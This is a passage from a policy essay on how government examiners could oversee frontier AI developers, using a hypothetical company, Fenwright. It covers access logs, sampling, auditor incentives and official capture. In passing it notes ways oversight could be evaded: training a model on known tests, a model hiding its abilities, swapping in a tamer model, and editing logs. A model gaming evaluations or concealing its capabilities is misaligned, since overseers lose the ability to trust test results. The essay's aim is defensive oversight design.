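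The third condition in the junkyard case conflicts with part of what Wills wants. Supervisors are useful because they can follow their judgement, but inspectors without a warrant must work within limits the law sets. The Los Angeles rule failed partly because police could inspect any hotel as often as they liked. The mining law required inspections at least four times a year. An AI law would have to specify how often examiners come, which premises and records they can inspect, and what happens if a company refuses. Examiners could still choose their questions within those limits.

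Examiners could manage without the exception. An inspector can demand records in writing through an administrative subpoena without suspecting a violation, as long as the company can challenge the subpoena before facing a penalty. If surprise matters, a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. The Supreme Court also said that officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard the records until a hearing. A developer could delay an examination by challenging a subpoena, but could rarely prevent it.

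The logs may also contain customers' conversations, which raises a separate problem. Hans (2018) warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that companies such as Uber and Airbnb were handing governments more data on individuals than ever "under the guise of regulatory oversight". An AI law should separate customers' chats from records of what staff and executives do, and require a stronger reason for opening the chats.

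American law also does little about foreign developers, which can train a model at home and use it internally without selling anything in the United States. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that governments will probably have to regulate foreign AI companies directly, though well-designed domestic laws can also influence conduct abroad. Neither approach would get an American examiner into a Chinese research cluster. That would take an agreement between governments, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AAL-4 audits to verify one. Still, foreign competition is a better argument against rules that slow down training than against checking who can use a model once it exists.

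### Permanent presence: carries over in part

A resident inspector is less useful at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant. Much of the work at a plant is physical, so an inspector learns a lot by watching. At an AI developer, the chief executive can run a model from a laptop, and an inspector in the next office would only see someone typing.

Surprise inspections are at least as valuable. According to the Tenth Circuit, the Supreme Court in the gun dealer's case contrasted firearms with faults in a building, which are hard to hide or fix quickly. Access to a model is more like a firearm, because someone can remove an executive's special permissions in seconds and then edit the log. An examiner who gave notice would therefore need a log that nobody at the company could alter.

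Fenwright could continuously copy its access log to a system outside the chief executive's control. This would achieve much of what inspectors achieve by arriving at odd hours, and it would cover every hour of the year.

A compulsory feed of this kind might face a legal challenge. Maine requires federally permitted lobster boats to carry a device that transmits their position whenever they are in the water, and five lobstermen sued. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Brief in Opposition* (2026), the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the three conditions from the junkyard case and left the tracking rule in place. But the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated, and AI developers probably wouldn't concede that about theirs. One of the lobstermen, Frank Thompson, asked the Supreme Court to overturn the rule, and in June the court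 asked the state to respond, Saving Seafood (2026) reported.

The speed of AI development is the main argument for continuous supervision. A developer can change a model, its safeguards or its tools within days, so a yearly report may soon be out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* would match the timing of checks to how quickly things change:

- Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year.
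- A training run, a release or an incident would trigger its own review.
- Automated monitoring would follow a system's behaviour and settings all the time.

Audit conclusions would also lapse if the company made an important change, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as important.

Rapid change is less of a problem for examining misuse by a company's leaders than for examining model safety. Fenwright may replace its best model every few months, but its chief executive, its board and its rules about who can overrule whom will probably stay much the same. A thorough yearly examination could cover those, and examiners could use the log to check what happened in between.

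Regular visits would still be useful for talking to people, because an engineer who wouldn't write to a supervisor from a company laptop might speak up in a private room. A dedicated team could hold private meetings at Fenwright every week without being based there, and would get to know the company well enough to notice when its answer to a familiar question changed. The team might also grow too fond of the people there, as resident inspectors sometimes do.

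### Samples picked by the examiner: carries over once the records are complete

The PCAOB can choose freely among a firm's audits because it knows what they are. Listed companies name their auditors in public filings, so a firm can't easily hide a client. An AI developer may have no complete list of its models, training runs and special access rights, in which case examiners can't select the unlisted ones.

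*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests "compute accounting", tracking what a company did with its computing power to check for omissions. Suppose Fenwright's cluster has 10,000 chips. Over 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the job records account for 7 million. The missing 200,000 could be repairs and idle time or a hidden training run, so an examiner would ask Fenwright to explain them.

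This method is much less useful against a chief executive who only wants to *use* a model. A session on eight chips for ten hours takes 80 chip-hours, about 0.001% of the month's total, which is too little to distinguish from time lost to repairs. To find it, examiners need a log of every session that nobody can edit. They could then check some sessions at random and others that look risky, such as any run from an executive's account or with the monitoring off.

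Brundage and co-authors placed tamper-evident logging of a developer's whole infrastructure at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible in January. A log of who runs one unreleased model is a much smaller job and should be possible sooner, but its builders will have to stop people from copying the weights to a machine without a log.

Examiners should also choose the tests they run on models. A developer that knew the tests in advance could train the model to pass them, just as KPMG's partners improved the work papers for audits they knew the PCAOB would inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission.

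### Graded findings and forced correction: carries over for conduct, but not yet for model safety

The NRC can grade a faulty fuel hose because it can estimate how much the fault raised the risk of an accident, but nobody can estimate with similar confidence how much a weakened safeguard raises the risk of a cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that no sufficiently detailed, generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI exist. If examiners copied the NRC's colour-coded grades now, the grades would look exact but be based on rough guesses.

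Wills sees the lack of criteria as a reason for supervision. Instead of working from fixed rules, supervisors could learn about the technology first, give informal advice, and step in only when they saw a serious problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks.

The opposite worry is that discretion without criteria is arbitrary. If a supervisor can delay any release that seems too dangerous, a developer can't know in advance what will pass, and a court will struggle to tell a careful order from a spiteful one. The supervisor could also treat a favoured company more leniently than its rival. Wills lists arbitrary decisions and uncertainty for companies among the drawbacks of supervision, and relies on good institutional design and staff to limit them.

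The two sides are partly talking about different powers. The case for discretion is strong when supervisors decide what to ask, because a bad question wastes some of the company's time and the answer may help to produce the missing criteria. It is much weaker when they decide what to forbid, because a bad order can do a developer great harm and there may be no agreed way to show that it was wrong. Bank examiners also rely on judgement when they rate managers, but they have a long record of failed banks to learn from.

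*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the full version of Wills's argument, holds that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal is important enough to outweigh the dangers of official discretion, and where supervision could actually succeed. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions. It is too early to conclude that the first is met, since Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028 and the licensed reviewers in the FRONTIER Act are still only a proposal. But audits that follow the company's own framework look unlikely to control the people who write it.

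Clear criteria for judging conduct are available now, and they don't depend on a theory of AI safety. An examiner can establish whether someone ran Fenwright's model with the monitoring off, whether another person approved it, and whether anyone altered the log or lied about it. The law could set out the consequence of each finding in advance, as the NRC's Action Matrix does for nuclear plants. A missing log entry might need only a correction, while a deleted log could lead to an order suspending the executive's access.

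A supervisor should have weaker powers over model safety until there are better ways to measure it. It could order a short delay, give written reasons, and let the developer appeal to someone independent. If several similar cases came out the same way, it could publish the principle as a rule. These limits would leave some dangerous releases to the developer's judgement, so a separate emergency power, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would be necessary.

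### Inspection of private auditors: carries over in part

The PCAOB's method needs settled auditing standards, many audits and good work papers. AI auditing has none of these yet, and the Illinois act even lets a developer restrict its auditor's note-taking.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That would fill a gap in the Illinois act. The body would need a guarantee that auditors keep proper records. It should also be able to check an auditor's conclusions against the developer's own logs, which the PCAOB can't do with a listed company's books.

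Inspecting auditors is a poor substitute for examining AI developers directly. It saves effort when there are thousands of companies to cover. But if ten developers each had one audit a year, inspectors would have only ten audits to review, and could examine all ten developers instead.

Another layer of checking would also need more experts, who are already scarce, and developers, auditors and the auditors' inspectors would all compete for them. Many of these experts own shares in AI companies, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting some of them do narrow technical tasks in an audit without leading it. Wills accepts that governments often won't match the industry's salaries, but thinks public service and real decision-making power would attract some talented people.

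The shortage is worst for work such as testing whether a model is hiding its abilities. It is ordinary work for a bank's technology examiner to check whether the chief executive's account appears in a log, who approved the access and whether anyone read the entry. An authority could start with those checks before hiring many AI specialists.

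## Choosing, paying and checking the examiners

An authority must decide who the examiners will be, who will pay them and who can tell them to stop, even if it starts with simple checks of accounts and logs. Economists have tested some of these choices at Indian factories and American banks.

### When factories stopped choosing their auditors

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The court tried to keep the auditors honest by limiting each firm to three years in a row at the same factory, requiring its teams to be recertified every two years, and letting the state's pollution board strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

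These rules didn't work. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably never took the measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the pollution board. The trial covered all 473 factories that had to hire private auditors under the scheme in two regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of these factories for new audit terms.

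| Decision | Ordinary terms | Trial terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The factory, at a price it negotiates | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who re-checks the readings? | Hardly anyone | Staff from engineering colleges, who repeat a random 20% of them unannounced |
| Does accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

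Late in the trial, the engineers also took readings at some factories audited on ordinary terms, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit on particulates (soot and dust) from their boilers. The engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit on ordinary terms, and about 5% on the trial terms.

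Some firms worked on both sets of terms at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked on the trial terms. Better auditors joining the trial therefore can't explain the difference. This matters to a legislature that relies on AI auditors' good reputations, because the terms changed what the same firms reported.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the trial factories than at ordinary ones (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. Part of the gap comes from a few very high readings at ordinary factories, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

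The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show which of them made the auditors more honest. Pollution readings in the trial group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which hints that the pay mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised that change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor on a flat fee can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings, and repeating them does little if the factory can keep hiring the most lenient auditor. Rotation clearly wasn't enough by itself, because the three-year limit was already in force.

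Illinois has chosen terms close to the ordinary ones for its AI audits. It could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a pool that developers must fund, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. Repeating the work is most useful for facts that both teams can establish in the same way. A second team that pulls a month of Fenwright's access logs should get the same names as the first, but the two may honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

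Honest reports also need consequences. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of these factories, so their owners had reason to fear a bad reading. The Illinois audit itself gives nobody the power to force a correction, so better auditors there might change less. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

### Random checks or an inspector's judgement

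Gujarat's pollution board also has its own inspectors, who normally decide which factories to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what happened when the board made more visits and couldn't choose where the extra ones went.

The trial covered 960 factories, 481 of which got extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials. Each of the 481 could expect a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but the factories followed the rules only slightly better.

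The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the inspectors chose. When the inspectors chose which factories to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. The researchers estimate that inspections the board chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

That last figure comes from a simulation fitted to the trial's data, on the assumption that the board chooses its visits to cut pollution as much as possible. It can't show what inspectors would do with the same freedom if they wanted to protect a friend or punish an enemy. The board's inspectors also had poor information about which factories were dirty, so they missed many of them even when they were trying to find them.

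An AI examiner who picks some sessions by risk and others at random can compare the results. Suppose Fenwright's log lists 10,000 sessions on its unreleased model and the examiners have time to check 100. They pick 80 that look risky, and a computer picks the other 20 at random. If they find 16 violations among the risky sessions and none among the random ones, they are probably good at judging risk. If they also find four among the random ones, the rate is 20% in both groups, and they need to rethink what they look for. Random selection also makes it harder for anyone to keep the chief executive's sessions out of the sample, or to claim that the examiners singled those sessions out.

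### Two sets of examiners at the same banks

Most American banks have a state charter, and so have both a state supervisor and a federal one. Since the mid-1990s the two have alternated examinations at many of these banks, on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks from 1996 to 2010.

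Federal examiners were much stricter than state examiners. They made 62% of all downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. The result of examining an AI developer's leaders may likewise depend heavily on who does the examining.

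Banks failed more often in states where the state examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts, and a bank with a wider gap between its state and federal ratings was more likely to fail later. These correlations don't prove that stricter ratings are more accurate, but they fit the idea that lenient examiners delay corrections. The study leaves out banks that were already in trouble at their last examination, because those banks don't alternate between state and federal examiners.

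The Conference of State Bank Supervisors sent the researchers comments on an early version of their study (CSBS 2012). Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks at the time, so a state supervisor could fairly ask whether they were neutral. Bank ratings are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for reasons why state examiners were softer than federal ones. Local unemployment had the largest effect, which suggests that state examiners worried about hurting the local economy. A shortage of money and skilled staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the "revolving door" through which examiners move to jobs at banks. The prospect of a bank job could still soften examiners, because a comparison of state and federal examiners wouldn't reveal an effect that was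 equal in both groups.

Supervision also became more lenient when banks moved from having both examiners in every cycle to having them take turns. Some banks seem to have tidied up their accounts before a federal examiner's turn. A legislature that wanted two sets of examiners at each AI developer would do better to send them together, or at least not to publish the schedule.

Individual examiners also differ within one system. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) finds that tougher examiners cause banks to hold more capital and lend less for years. Examiners' ratings predict a bank's later decline better than a simple model based only on hard data, so their discretion shouldn't be removed altogether. But moderate limits on how much weight an examiner can give to subjective judgements make the predictions more accurate. At an AI developer, two examiners could rate the leadership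 separately, with fixed weights for each part of the rating, and explain any disagreement in writing.

### How a company wins over its examiners

A company can capture its examiners without bribing anyone. The state bank examiners apparently went easy on banks because they cared about local jobs. A national AI supervisor might go easy on Fenwright because ministers or members of Congress think the country needs the company to stay ahead of foreign rivals. That pressure would be stronger if the supervisor also had to promote the AI industry, so a legislature should give that job to someone else.

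Examiners who lack staff or expertise also depend on the company to explain what they are looking at. If nobody on the team can read a log, the examiners will find it hard to reject a friendly engineer's explanation for a gap in it. Training and higher pay would help, and so would a second team that doesn't rely on the same engineer.

An authority could stagger the rotation of examiners to limit friendships with company staff without losing everyone who knows the company at once. In a team of eight, two people could leave each year, so that each examiner stays for four years and the team always includes several who remember what Fenwright said at the last examination.

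Limits on industry jobs are harder to set. KPMG hired a PCAOB inspector who brought a stolen list with him, which is a good argument for a waiting period. But there are few frontier developers, and many of the people qualified to examine them will eventually want to work for one, so a five-year ban on joining any of them would deter a lot of good applicants. A two-year ban on joining a developer that the examiner has examined would address the worst conflicts while deterring fewer applicants. Examiners should also have to sell their shares in AI companies and report any job offer at once.

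### Fees, taxes and budgets

Whether an examiner's salary comes from a company matters less than whether the company can take the money elsewhere. Gujarat's factories could, and American banks can to some extent, because a bank that changes its charter changes its supervisor and often its fees. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 because the OCC was scrutinising its property appraisals more closely, according to an official inquiry that Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues cite. AI developers should therefore have no choice of supervisor, and no way to lower their fee by changing their legal form or moving to another state.

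Funding the supervisor from general taxation removes its financial link with the industry, but the supervisor must then compete with schools and roads for money every year. A compulsory fee gives it a steadier income as long as the law lets it spend what it collects. The fee offers little protection against cuts if another body approves the budget, as the PCAOB found when the SEC cut its budget.

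An AI supervisor would have the extra problem of relying on very few payers. If fees were based on revenue, one developer might supply 40% of the budget. The supervisor would then have to dismiss staff if that developer failed or won an exemption. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting the budget for several years at a time and keeping a reserve.

### Pressure from above

The recent changes at the PCAOB, the NRC and the bank agencies show how much a government can alter an examiner within about two years without repealing the law that gives the examiner its powers. The government can replace the leaders, cut the staff or tell them to look for different things.

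Elected officials have a good claim to some of this control. If nobody could direct the examiners, they might pursue their own theories of AI risk at great cost to companies, and voters could not stop them. It is hard, though, to let a government set policy without also letting it decide how examiners treat a particular company. One workable rule is that officials may give examiners general instructions in public but may not tell them to open, close or soften the examination of a named developer.

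That rule is weaker for AI than for banking. An instruction that applies to thousands of banks is hard to aim at one of them, but an instruction about "developers with more than 10,000 chips and a majority foreign investor" might apply only to Fenwright. Examiners should therefore publish every instruction with its reasons and a list of the companies it affects. Where the courts allow limits on dismissal, fixed terms that end in different years would also make it harder to replace all the supervisor's leaders at once.

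### When officials use the examination for their own ends

The Gujarat and bank studies didn't test what happens when an official uses examiners against a company, so the argument for protecting companies is based mostly on how the powers work.

Suppose a senior official asks Fenwright to retrain Fen to play down a scandal before an election, and Fenwright refuses. The next week examiners arrive, as they are entitled to, and find some missing log entries, as they would at any large company. A rival with just as many missing entries gets a reminder by email, while Fenwright gets an order that delays its next release by three months. Because the finding is real, the official can put pressure on Fenwright without mentioning the scandal again.

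Favouritism is harder to see because it consists mainly of things examiners don't do. They might postpone a visit, accept a weak explanation or leave a finding out of the report. The favoured company won't complain, and if the reports are secret, its rivals can't compare its treatment with theirs.

Officials could also try to take control of the model. They could ask for a copy of the weights "for testing", or for a permanent account that runs the unreleased model without monitoring. They could try to use an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act to bar particular people at Fenwright from using the model until only compliant staff had access. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether there was an emergency. Officials would then have the same unmonitored use of a powerful model that the examination was meant to deny the chief executive.

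Examinations would give a government an unusually convenient way to put pressure on a developer, because they need no suspicion of wrongdoing and reveal a great deal about how a company works. Governments can already apply pressure through contracts, export rules and prosecutors, and refusing to create examiners wouldn't remove those tools.

Examiners could also protect the public from officials. If Fenwright's chief executive secretly lets an intelligence agency use the unreleased model, an examiner who reads the access log may be the only outsider who could notice. The log should include government users, and the examiners should report what they find to someone outside the department that uses the model.

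### Which safeguards work against what

| Safeguard | What it is best at preventing | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A narrow mandate in law | Endless or unrelated demands | The wording is vague, or examiners simply neglect a favoured company |
| Appeals to an independent body | Coercion of a company | The company fears revenge, or has been treated too well to appeal |
| An inspector general | Careless work, hidden favouritism, misuse of data | The office is small, late or without a permanent head |
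| Legislative oversight | Secret pressure from the executive | The governing party controls the committee, or its members apply pressure themselves |
| Split authority | One official controlling both the examination and the penalty | Each body delays or leaves the problem to the other |

A mandate should limit both what examiners can ask for and what the government does with the information. Otherwise a tax office, an immigration agency or a rival friendly with the government could obtain Fenwright's internal messages. An appeal body should publish its decisions, at least in anonymized form, because confidential appeals can also suppress valid findings.

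An inspector general can review problems that nobody appeals. The FDIC's, for example, found poorly documented examinations, which banks had little reason to complain about. The OCC is part of the Treasury, whose inspector general covers bank supervision and reports to both the Secretary and Congress. According to Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the office had 154 full-time staff in March 2026 and covered nearly everything the department does except tax collection. Much of the report concerns pandemic relief. An AI supervisor would need an inspector general with its own technical staff, because an office with so many other duties might never review the AI examinations.

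One audit in the same report shows why someone should check where the data goes. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, holds sensitive reports that banks must file to help detect money laundering, and gives some other agencies bulk access to them. Treasury OIG found that the bureau hadn't documented those agencies' need for bulk access or reviewed it periodically. Several agencies had no signed agreement for their access. These gaps are worrying even if nobody abused the data, because an official who wanted to would have met few obstacles. The bureau accepted all 14 recommendations.

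The weakness of inspectors general is that the president appoints them, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss them. A deputy signed the Treasury report, which suggests that the top post had no confirmed holder. Congress can ask questions that a nervous deputy might avoid, and it can send the GAO, as it did after Davis-Besse, but a committee controlled by the president's party may prefer not to do either.

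Splitting authority can protect a company from one hostile official, but it can also keep officials from acting. Washington Mutual, a lender with $300 billion in assets, failed in 2008 under two federal supervisors. Agarwal and colleagues cite a congressional investigation that blamed the failure largely on delayed corrections caused by the supervisors' inconsistent oversight.

A better split would set different rules for examinations and penalties. Different people would appoint the leaders of two bodies. Either body could open an examination, so a friend in one couldn't keep examiners away from Fenwright. Suspending a model or removing an executive's access would require both bodies to agree, which would prevent an enemy in one from shutting Fenwright down. In an emergency, one body could act alone for a few days. To prevent either body from using examinations as harassment, the law would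 need to limit their number each year, with an exception for serious incidents.

### The break-in at a bank supervisor

Examiners also attract thieves, because they collect many companies' secrets in one place. In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) said that a security incident had affected a limited number of its email accounts, with no sign of any impact on the financial sector. Six weeks later, it told Congress that this was a major incident. The intruder had read emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances, which the agency used in its examinations.

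The intruder got in through a service account, which software uses for routine jobs. The account had administrator privileges over the email system. Microsoft noticed the strange activity and warned the OCC on February 11, 2025, and the OCC disabled the account the next day, according to its letter to bank chief executives. OCC examiners would probably have criticised a bank for leaving such a powerful account open to misuse. Rodney Hood, the agency's acting head, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

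The intruder reportedly read more than 150,000 emails from about 100 regulators' accounts. TechRadar's *US regulator OCC notifies Congress of major security breach* attributes these figures to anonymous sources in another outlet's report. In mid-April, two months after closing the account, the OCC was still working out what the stolen emails contained and whether they included bank customers' data.

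Some banks became more careful about what they sent to the OCC. Bank of America reportedly moved its information to channels it considered safer, while Citigroup changed nothing, reportedly because of existing oversight conditions (The Paypers, *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*). A company that must hand over its secrets can't protect itself by withholding them, so the authority that demands them must protect them.

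### What this means for model weights

The OCC could reset its passwords after the break-in, but nobody can recall a copied set of weights, and a thief could run the model indefinitely with its safeguards removed. An authority that kept the weights of every frontier model would also be the best single target in the industry. The authority therefore shouldn't hold any weights, even encrypted, and its examiners shouldn't have accounts that can copy them.

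Most checks on a company's leaders don't involve running a model. When examiners need to test one, Fenwright's engineers could run it on an isolated machine at the company while the examiners choose the questions and watch. The examiners would leave with the results. This would also make it harder for a hostile official to use the examination to obtain the model.

Fenwright could cheat by running a tamer model for the test. Examiners can make this harder with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if even one number in the file does. Fenwright would give the examiners each model's hash when training ends. Before a test, the examiners would use their own software to recalculate the hash from the file on the isolated machine and compare the two. A match shows that the file is the one Fenwright registered, but the examiners would still need the records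 of computing use and the access logs to check whether Fenwright registered every model and whether anyone made another copy.

The examiners' notes need nearly as much protection as the weights. A report that explains how the chief executive could switch off the monitoring would also help a spy or an official who wanted to switch it off. The authority should keep such details on an isolated system, delete what it no longer needs and record everyone who opens a file. If it loses a developer's secrets, it should have to tell the developer within 72 hours, the same deadline that the FRONTIER Act would set for developers who find unauthorised access to their weights.

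## Planning an examination that covers the company's leadership

Suppose Congress has created an authority with these protections, and its examiners are about to visit Fenwright. They want to know whether anyone in the company's leadership misused the unreleased model during the past year. The examiners start with clear criteria, because Fenwright's rules require a second person to approve every session an executive runs on the model and forbid anyone to run it unmonitored.

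### Deciding whose conduct to examine

The easiest list to write is based on job title and covers the chief executive and their direct reports. Fenwright could hardly dispute it, but it could miss an assistant who uses the chief executive's account, a founder who sits on the board without a job at the company, and the administrators who would carry out an improper order. The examiners could instead list everyone who can run the model with special permissions, change its safeguards or edit its logs. That list would cover more people, but the examiners would have to build it from Fenwright's own records, which may be out of date.

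Combining the two lists takes little work, and at Fenwright it produces a list of six executives and 14 administrators. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on how people could secretly tamper with AI models, gives a good reason to include the executives. Senior leaders can often override security controls, and they face weaker institutional constraints than other insiders. The paper describes nation states as the most likely attackers, however, so the examiners can fairly tell Fenwright's leaders that being on the list is not an accusation.

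If a log or an interview later shows that someone should have been on the list, the examiners need to find out why they missed that person. An account that several people share is itself a finding, because nobody can tell which of them used it.

### Mapping what each person can reach

The examiners next work out which models and safeguards each person can reach directly, and which they could order someone else to change. Part of the result might look like this:

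| Person | Run the unreleased model | Switch off its monitoring | Edit its access log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Yes | By ordering an administrator to do it | By ordering an administrator to do it |
| Chief executive's assistant | Through the chief executive's account | No | No |
| Head of safety | Yes | Only with a second approver | No |
| Cluster administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

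The administrator could misuse the model and hide the misuse without help, while the chief executive would need one obedient administrator. The examiners should report both weaknesses even if nobody has exploited them.

Fenwright's managers could fill in this table in an afternoon, and they would know about informal arrangements. The examiners could also export the permissions from the computer systems, which takes longer but is less prone to error. The examiners need both, because the exported permissions won't show that an engineer will do whatever the chief executive asks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, warn that a review of governance can lose touch with technical reality. They give the example of Equifax, a credit bureau that had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but left known vulnerabilities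 unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

Differences between the managers' answers and the exported permissions are worth investigating. If the computing records show a model that nobody listed, the examiners should stop and redo this step, because the rest of the plan depends on it.

### Getting the logs from someone the executives don't control

The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a guide for bank examiners, includes an example in which examiners draw a random sample from a list of loans that the bank's managers provided. Relying on the managers' list is convenient and usually safe for loans, because a loan also leaves traces with the borrower and in the accounts, but a session on a model may leave few traces outside the company.

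Fenwright's security team could supply the access log and explain every field in it, but the head of that team reports to the chief executive. If Fenwright rents its computers, the cloud company will have records that Fenwright's executives can't edit. But those records may show only that a machine was running, not who was using it.

The best source is a continuous copy of the log, held by an outside custodian in storage that Fenwright can add to but can't change. Someone has to pay for the copy and guard it. No such copy will exist for the year before the first examination, so the examiners will have to use Fenwright's own log, compare it with whatever other records they can get, and state in their report that the evidence for that year is weaker.

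They also have to decide how much warning to give. The NRC normally tells a nuclear plant at least 90 days ahead which subjects its new engineering inspection will cover, according to the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026). That much notice would be fine for Fenwright's policies and organisation charts, which take time to collect, but the custodian should seal the logs before Fenwright hears that the examiners are coming.

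The examiners should suspect that someone edited the log if Fenwright's copy later differs from the custodian's, or if entries reached the custodian hours after the events they describe.

### Checking that the log is complete

A genuine log can still lack important entries. The simplest check is to number the entries, so that a deletion leaves a gap. A stronger one is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes or removes an old entry, the hashes no longer match unless they also recalculate every later one. To detect such a recalculation, the custodian can write down the latest hash each day.

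Neither method detects a session that never reached the log. To find one, the examiners need records that Fenwright keeps for other purposes, such as the cluster's job records, network traffic or the building's door badges. Similarly, under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors compare samples of the performance figures that plants report with the raw data in operating logs and maintenance records.

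The examiners can also use two incomplete records to estimate how much is missing from both. Suppose the access log lists 37 sessions by executives. Fenwright keeps network records for only part of the year, and they show 28 executive sessions, of which 26 (about 93%) are also in the log. If the log contains the same share of all executive sessions, the total is about $37 \times 28 / 26 \approx 40$. The examiners have seen 39 (the 37 in the log and two more in the network records), so roughly one is missing from both.

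The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that a session missing from one record is no more likely to be missing from the other, so it would be too low if someone erased the same sessions from both. The examiners should look first at the two sessions that appear only in the network records, since somebody may have had a reason to remove them from the log.

Examiners can also arrange test sessions at times they choose and check whether the log records them. If a faulty log loses one session in ten, the chance that all 30 test sessions appear is only about 4% ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$). This method works well for detecting accidental losses but badly against someone who deletes only the sessions they want to hide, because that person would leave the test sessions in the log.

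The examiners will know that these checks have failed if an email or an interview mentions a session that none of the records contain.

### Choosing which sessions to check

Suppose that during the year Fenwright had 5,000 privileged sessions, in which someone used permissions that most staff don't have. Executives ran 40 of these. Five of the 40 were improper, but the examiners don't know that yet.

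The chance that a random sample includes at least one improper session is $1 - C(N-K, n)/C(N, n)$, where $N$ is the number of sessions the examiners choose from, $K$ is the number of those that are improper, and $n$ is the sample size. $C(a, b)$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$, so the fraction is the chance that every session in the sample is proper.

| What the examiners do | N | K | n | Chance of picking an improper session |
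| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let management leave out the executives | 4,960 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Choose at random from all sessions | 5,000 | 5 | 100 | 9.6% |
| Choose at random from the executives' sessions | 40 | 5 | 20 | 97.6% |
| Do the same, when three of the improper sessions are missing from the log | 37 | 2 | 20 | 79.6% |
| Check all the executives' sessions | 40 | 5 | 40 | 100% |

The examiners do far better with 20 well-chosen sessions than with 100 picked at random from the whole log. They would need to check about 2,250 of the 5,000 sessions at random to have a 95% chance of including an improper one.

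Sampling more of the log won't uncover sessions that are missing from it. If the log has only two of the five improper sessions, examiners who check all 37 remaining executive sessions will still miss the other three, and if it has none of the five, they can check every entry and find nothing wrong. They should therefore finish the completeness checks before they spend time on a larger sample.

The OCC has a table of sample sizes for a slightly different purpose, which is to show that the share of bad items is probably below a chosen limit. Its strictest limit is 1%. If examiners check 299 random items and find no problems, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all items are bad. At Fenwright, that result would be almost useless, because it could still hold if all 40 executive sessions were improper. Those sessions make up only 0.8% of the total.

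The guide is more helpful on small, risky groups. In an invented example, examiners select 24 of 100 loans, including all four in the two riskiest categories. All four are wrong, compared with one of the other 20. The guide also advises examiners to consider reviewing every item when a group is smaller than the sample size in the table. For 95% confidence and a limit of 5%, that size is 59, so the examiners should check all 40 executive sessions.

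The examiners should also check some of the other 4,960 sessions, since an executive could have asked someone else to run the model. If they choose 59 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of those sessions were improper. Almost 250 could still be improper, so the examiners should add any that look suspicious, such as those run with the monitoring off. The 40 and the 59 make 99 sessions, about as much work as the random 100.

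Nobody at Fenwright should learn which sessions the examiners have chosen until the logs are sealed. KPMG altered past audit work after obtaining stolen lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect, and someone at Fenwright could alter the logs in the same way.

### Recognising an improper session

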